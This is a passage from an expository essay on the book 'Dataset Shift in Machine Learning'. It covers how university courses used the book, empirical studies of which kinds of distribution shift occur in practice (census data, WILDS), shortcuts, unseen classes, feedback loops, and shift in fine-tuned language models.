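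The book's appearances in the 2020, 2022 and 2023 lectures are not independent. Kellis credits his slides to Sontag and two colleagues, and every version gives the book's title as "Dataset in Machine Learning", without "Shift". The 2019 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, for *6.S897/HST.956 Machine Learning for Healthcare*, list two papers on medical data as references, so the book may have entered the course in 2020. By 2023 the suggestions for further reading no longer included it. Kellis ends with six additional references, all published between 2016 and 2021.

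### A presentation of chapter 1

Desh Raj's slides, *When Training and Test Sets are Different*, come closest to teaching Storkey's chapter as written. The slides don't include a course name or date, so the audience may have been a class or an informal reading group.

Raj begins with three practical cases: software moved to another device, an ageing system for detecting network intrusions, and a spam filter trained on other people's mail. He explains the difference between conditional and generative models, then covers all six of Storkey's categories. He also keeps the comparison of Gaussian processes with support vector machines, which a lecturer short of time might well cut.

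His treatment of the straight-line figure is faithful to the chapter. He describes the weighted line as "less computation but not global" and the more flexible model as "global but wasteful". Unlike the MIT slides, his slides explain why Storkey doubts that weighting is fundamental.

Raj leaves out the Gaussian process method for a changed mix of sources, which takes up about a fifth of the chapter. The cut was reasonable for a general talk, since the method requires several techniques that the chapter doesn't teach from scratch. He also leaves out the division of source component shift into mixture, factor and mixing forms. As a result, source component shift, which Storkey suspects is the most common category, gets only a short definition and a comparison with sample selection bias.

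A smaller omission concerns imbalanced data. Raj explains how a generative model can correct the class proportions but leaves out Storkey's point about the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Someone who learned the topic from the slides might correct the probabilities and still use 50% as the threshold for predicting a loan default.

Raj ends with Storkey's advice to check a model in its real environment before release. This advice is practical because a few labelled test examples can be enough to reveal a shift, though the slide omits this.

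### How well the book works as a textbook

Chapter 1 is the easiest part of the book to teach separately. It introduces its own terms, and its examples need little technical background. MIT's slides cite only this chapter by name, and Raj presents only this chapter from the book. Pennsylvania's reading list is the exception because it also includes two research chapters.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues provide a single 12-page reference list for all the chapters. They also include a four-page section on notation, so a student can move between chapters without learning a completely new set of symbols.

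The chapters vary widely in the background they require. Chapter 2 is a ten-page philosophical essay. Chapter 6 includes a section on information geometry, which studies families of probability distributions as if they were curved spaces, and chapter 8 has an appendix of proofs. These are reasonable choices for research papers, but a course that assigned the chapters in order would keep changing its prerequisites.

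The book has no exercises, and its table of contents lists no section on code. MIT's course had to supply this practice itself, through a problem set that covered dataset shift and two other topics and was due ten days after the 2020 lecture. A lecturer would also have to correct some formulas, such as the cross-validation equations in chapter 7, before assigning them as programming tasks.

The article by Moreno-Torres and his colleagues suits a short unit well. It is ten pages long, covers the main types of shift and is organised around definitions that fit on slides. Storkey's chapter is 26 pages long and gives more attention to how each kind of shift arises. Weimer's class had access to both, and he based the structure of his lecture on the shorter article.

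### The workshop talks as teaching material

Students could watch some of the authors explain their ideas before the book appeared. The recording of Storkey (2007), in *When Training and Test Distributions are Different*, is dated 25 February 2007 and had 7,013 views by April 2026. This is a respectable number for a specialised workshop talk, but it does not show how many viewers were students or how many watched the whole lecture.

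MERLOT, a catalogue of online teaching materials, also lists talks from the workshop. One entry, *A Domain Adaptation Formal Framework Addressing the Training/Test Distribution Gap*, is on the same subject as Ben-David's chapter. Another, *A Divergence Prior for Adaptive Learning*, is for a talk that did not become a chapter. Both descriptions only repeat the workshop's abstract, so a teacher would have to watch the videos to find out what the talks cover or how difficult they are.

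The catalogue has fields for user ratings, learning exercises and course portfolios, but the two entries show none. The entries are evidence that someone made the talks available to teachers, but not that any teacher used them.

The University of Maryland (2020) hosts slides from a research talk on work by Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University. The slides cite the book and then present the group's own methods, which use causal graphs to specify the shifts that a model should withstand. The citation shows the book's influence on research presentations, but the talk was not part of a course.

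### Courses that use other material

Two universities are too few to show how widely lecturers have used the book, and several courses on closely related subjects rely on other sources. Stanford's CS329D is a course on distribution shift. Its *Weekly Schedule*, apparently from 2023, does not include the book, although it covers covariate shift, label shift, domain adaptation and worst-case methods, all of which have counterparts in the book.

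Some courses recommend newer textbooks. The German research centre CISPA offered a course on robust machine learning in winter 2023, and its *Course Schedule* lists three chapters of Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) as recommended reading for the opening lecture. A course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County has no required textbook and takes its readings from conference papers (UMBC, 2024). The instructor also recommends reference books that their authors have put online for free.

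Columbia's *B9145*, a course on reliable statistical learning, approaches similar questions differently. Its first weeks use Martin Wainwright's 2019 textbook for the general theory of learning. It then moves to distributional robustness, the study of how well a model does under the worst distribution in a specified set. Chapter 10 of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* takes a similar approach, but the readings for those sessions are more recent papers.

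The number of topics has also grown since 2009. A Technion course planned for spring 2025 lists twelve, and covariate shift is only part of one. Another is performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it is later used on. For example, a bank that predicts someone will default may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The book's usual setting of one training distribution and one test distribution does not include this feedback, so a lecturer would need other readings for it.

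## The problem students were taught to put first, and the shifts found in practice

Someone who read all of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* would probably think of the problem as one with two fixed distributions that have the same $p(y|x)$. The developer has labelled examples from one and unlabelled inputs from the other, and the task is to derive a statistical correction, usually a set of weights. This is an inference from the book's contents, since no survey or coursework shows what students concluded.

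### Where the pages go

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues put five of the ten technical chapters under the heading "Algorithms for Covariate Shift", and these five fill more than half of the pages. One of them, chapter 10, considers deletions that can violate the covariate shift assumption. Without it, the other four still fill nearly half of the pages.

Chapter 1 has a similar imbalance. Storkey spends about four pages on simple covariate shift, mostly arguing that it needs no correction, and less than one page on domain shift. Yet he ends the chapter by suggesting that domain shift and source component shift may deserve more study.

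Storkey also includes the two-sample setting in his definition of the field. Transfer learning uses data from several partly related scenarios to improve prediction in one of them, and he describes dataset shift as the case with only two scenarios, one of which has no labels. On the next page, he questions the two-sample setting and asks whether this case deserves study in its own right.

The chapters by Corfield, Hein and Ben-David also go beyond covariate shift, and with Storkey's they total about 70 pages. But most of the methods a student could implement from the book are for covariate shift.

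### Why covariate shift was a sensible place to start

In chapter 11, Shimodaira attributes the appeal of covariate shift to its "simple structure", which made a clear solution possible. He considers selection bias without a specific structure difficult, and says researchers who face it may have to give up on unbiased estimates.

The mathematics supports him, because the identity behind weighting can be proved in one line of algebra and there is no comparable result if $p(y|x)$ can change arbitrarily.

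The models of the time also gave weighting something to correct, because researchers often had little data and chose simple models.

None of this makes covariate shift common, but Storkey offered no measurements to support his own candidate, source component shift.

### Census and traffic records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured which kind of shift was responsible when models failed in a new place. They compared 22 learning methods, with 200 settings each, on five datasets in table form. In most tests, they trained a model on data from one state or city and tested it on data from another.

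They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) to find out how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in $p(x)$ and how much from changes in $p(y|x)$. The earlier case of the toy filter can illustrate the method. The filter blocks every message containing "prize", and prior probability shift raises its error from 25% to 34%.

1. Construct a shared input distribution, proportional to $p_{tr}(x)\,p_{te}(x)/(p_{tr}(x)+p_{te}(x))$, which favours inputs common in both data sets. Here 42% of its messages contain the word.
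2. Move from the training inputs to the shared ones, keeping the training $p(y|x)$. The error falls from 25.0% to 23.8%.
3. Replace the training $p(y|x)$ with the test $p(y|x)$. The error rises to 38.7%.
4. Move from the shared inputs to the test inputs. The error falls to 34.0%.

Step 3 adds 14.9 points to the loss, while steps 2 and 4 together remove 5.9. The change in $p(y|x)$ therefore accounts for more than the whole loss. A developer can reach the shared distribution by reweighting with chapter 9's classifier, so the book's technique is useful for diagnosis even when the covariate shift assumption doesn't hold. However, step 3 requires labelled test data.

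The table gives the results for the seven comparisons that Liu and his co-authors show in detail. The last column shows how closely a model's accuracy in training predicted its accuracy in the test, across all the methods and settings. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

| Task and change | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to $p(y\mid x)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
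| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row because they had found so few cases dominated by $p(x)$. They drew 80% of the training data from the younger group and reversed the proportions in the test data. In both rows where $p(x)$ dominated, a model that did well in training usually did well in the test too. In the other rows, training accuracy was a poor guide to which model to use.

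The pattern held more widely. The paper's introduction attributes the loss mainly to $p(y|x)$ in 80% of 169 pairs of training and test data. A later passage gives 87.2%, counting pairs where $p(y|x)$ caused more than half of the loss. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are large majorities. The evidence is narrower than it may seem, because the 169 pairs come from seven settings with one training source each, and nearly all the changes are geographical.

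These results count against the emphasis of part III, but they support chapter 1. The analysis puts every change in $p(y|x)$ in the same category, whatever caused it. The toy filter's loss came from prior probability shift, which Storkey covers. For the census data, Liu and colleagues suspect missing columns, such as local economic conditions that affect income and differ between states. That is close to Storkey's source component shift, with local conditions in place of the unrecorded factory.

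Earlier benchmarks had partly hidden the problem. Researchers often test whether a model trained on one demographic group works for another. In five popular datasets, a model trained on the largest group made only slightly more errors on the smallest group than the best model for that group did. A researcher who used only those datasets could reasonably have concluded that $p(y|x)$ was stable.

Wang, Liu and colleagues later enlarged their study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), which covers 45 methods and 172 pairs from eight datasets. Changes in $p(y|x)$ were again the most common. Methods designed to withstand worst-case changes did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model class mattered more than which worst cases a method guarded against.

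Collecting more data often looked more promising than trying another algorithm. After training an income model on 20,000 Californians, Liu and colleagues found that $p(y|x)$ differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. A developer could collect labels from that group first, or look for a missing column that explains the difference. Liu and colleagues also found that a small labelled validation set from the test population helped a lot, which agrees with Storkey's advice.

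*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes research on changes in $p(y|x)$ as still limited compared with the large literature on changes in $p(x)$. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt built a separate collection of 15 classification tasks because they thought tabular data lacked high-quality benchmarks.

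### Photographs, comments and code

Covariate shift is more plausible for photographs. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determined the label. Liu and colleagues make this argument for both images and text but did not test it.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Each example comes from a recorded domain $d$, such as a hospital or a camera, and the training and test data mix the domains in different proportions:

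$$P_{tr}=\sum_d q_d^{tr}P_d,\qquad P_{te}=\sum_d q_d^{te}P_d.$$

This is Storkey's source component shift with the sources labelled. In several of the datasets, though, the test domains never occur in training. Storkey's Gaussian process method is for the reverse case, in which a training source is absent from the test data.

The table shows five of the ten datasets. CORAL makes the averages and covariances of a network's features similar across domains. It resembles kernel mean matching but changes the features instead of the weights. IRM looks for features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO minimises the loss on the domain where it is highest. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

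| Task | Without the shift | With the shift | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, worst region in later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

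The first two columns of scores are for ordinary training. The special methods made a clear improvement only on toxic comments, where a minority group needed more weight. This result is encouraging for weighting, although the best score was still far below the average of 92.2.

A model may score lower in a new place because the images there are harder, not because of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded wheat heads are harder for any model to detect. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced some of the training images with images from the test regions and tested on those regions again. The score rose from 49.6 to 63.3, so the difficulty of the test images explained only part of the errors.

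The benchmark can't show how often shifts hurt performance, because its creators chose datasets with large performance drops. They also list datasets with real shifts but no appreciable drop, including ones for recognizing objects while driving in different places and for classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews across users and time.

The second version of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but kept the labelled data and scoring the same, according to the WILDS website. This brought the benchmark closer to the setting the book's algorithms were designed for. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark* (2021) tested leading methods that use the unlabelled data and found that they had limited success.

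Scores have risen since. For identifying animal species in images from new cameras, the best score in the original paper was 32.8, and ordinary training scored 31.0. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 46.0, from December 2022. A larger network with ordinary training had reached 41.4, so about two thirds of the gain from 31.0 to 46.0 required no special method for shift.

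The gap between familiar and new cameras narrowed much less. Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)* lists the same leading method at 59.9 on familiar cameras, which puts the gap at 13.9 points, down from 16.0 originally. These are second-hand figures for one dataset, but they suggest that better models can improve performance on both familiar and new cameras without removing most of the drop caused by a shift.

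Careful tuning also matters. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to training settings improved the ordinary baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on the land-use task. On the animal-species task, validation scores were only weakly related to test scores, so a developer could easily choose the wrong version of a model.

Real shifts are also harder to monitor than artificial ones. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods that predict a model's performance from unlabelled data. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.

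### Shortcuts, new classes and feedback

The book's usual setting leaves out several problems that its definition of dataset shift technically includes. One is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the output in training but not in use. Koh and colleagues mention Waterbirds, a dataset made by altering the backgrounds of bird photographs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the training set has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, with water behind 95% of the waterbirds and land behind 95% of the landbirds.

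A classifier that uses only the background has a training error of 5%. If birds and backgrounds are paired at random in the test data, its error there is 50%. As long as the bird is always clearly visible, $p(y|x)$ hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift in the book's terms. Weighting the expected pairs by 0.53 and the unexpected pairs by 10 raises the classifier's training error to 50% too. Importance-weighted cross-validation would expose the shortcut, though the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 190.

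If every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, there would be no waterbirds over land or landbirds over water to weight more heavily. The book's vocabulary also doesn't explain why a network capable of recognising birds would learn backgrounds instead. Storkey shows that a correct conditional model remains correct under covariate shift, but doesn't show that training will find one.

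A class that was absent from training causes a different failure. Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier was trained only on foxes and badgers, but the test photographs show 40% foxes, 30% badgers and 30% wolves. The classifier labels every fox and badger correctly but labels every wolf a fox. The confusion matrix method for estimating class shares would then put foxes at 70%, and collecting more unlabelled photographs would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

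This is still dataset shift, because $p(x,y)$ has changed. It could also be called prior probability shift, since the share of wolves has risen from zero, but the standard correction for that shift requires every class to occur in the training data. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems showing that detecting the unfamiliar photographs is impossible in general. Any practical detector therefore needs assumptions about how new classes differ from old ones.

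The two-sample setting also leaves out feedback, which can determine a model's next training set. Suppose 60% of applicants with some profile would repay a loan, and a bank stops lending to this group if fewer than half of its past loans to them were repaid. After ten loans, there is a 17% chance that four or fewer have been repaid. If that happens, the bank stops lending to people with this profile and never collects the evidence it would need to correct its mistake.

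Hein's model can describe one round of this as input-dependent selection, but it has no term for how one model's decisions change the next model's training distribution. The game in Chapter 10 comes closer, though its filter stays fixed once trained.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar loop for language models. Users adapt their prompts to a model's answers, automated evaluators shape future training data, and further training changes the next model. The work calls this loop a new feature of deploying such models, but the loan example shows that feedback itself is not new. The work also compares keeping a model reliable to monitoring a changing system, which describes the bank's problem better than a single comparison between training and test data does.

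### Large pretrained models

Language models usually learn first from a very broad mixture of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on narrower data, such as users' questions paired with good answers, so it is no longer obvious which data the training distribution $p_{tr}$ refers to.

Researchers still use the old vocabulary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into covariate, label and concept shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats unfamiliar words and writing styles as covariate shift. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) calls a fixed $p(y|x)$ a common assumption. It applies the idea to tasks by training a model on part of a range of tasks and testing it on the rest. The book is the first reference in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization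 in Foundation Models* (2026), although the entry has a fragment of the title where the editors' names should be.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) made the most direct measurement of shift in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a million conversations with OpenAI's models. They divided the English prompts by date, type of user and location, and fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 samples, which gave 81 models. They tested these models on prompts from other periods, groups or places.

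Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model with the same base that had been fine-tuned on data like the test prompts. Across 192 pairings of training and test data, the models without matching training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average. They lost 88% when the training and test data came from different user groups.

These are large effects, but a 73% loss rate doesn't mean performance fell by 73%, since two equally good models would each lose half their contests if there were no ties. The base models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

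Seegmiller and Preum call the change covariate shift, but their design doesn't show that $p(y|x)$ stayed the same. The training answers came from several OpenAI models. If the mix of models varied across periods or groups, the rival may have learned better answers to similar prompts. Part of its advantage would then come from a change in $p(y|x)$.

They held pretraining fixed and measured only the shift between the fine-tuning prompts and the test prompts. This is a sensible way to isolate one stage, and the book's terms fit it fairly well. A developer could use chapter 9's classifier to test whether new prompts differ from the fine-tuning prompts. But a prompt unlike the fine-tuning prompts may be common in the pretraining text, so the result wouldn't show whether the prompt is new to the model.

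If the pretraining text is undisclosed, the developer cannot calculate $w(x)$ for the model's whole training history. Kernel mean matching and the classifier both need a sample of training inputs, and so does checking the support. The general definition of dataset shift still applies in principle, because the model learned from some distribution, but the developer can't compare that distribution with any other.

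This can make a test score misleading. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 public exam questions correctly. If half of the questions and their answers were in its pretraining text and it got all of those right, it got only 80% of the others right. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but may still fail when users' goals or unstated assumptions change. Two users can type the same words and want different answers. If the prompt doesn't include the difference, a new mix of users changes $p(y|x)$, just as a new mix of factories changed the breakage rate.

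A developer can still ask people to grade a random sample of answers to recent prompts. This doesn't require access to the pretraining text, but the developer needs a new sample as users and models change.
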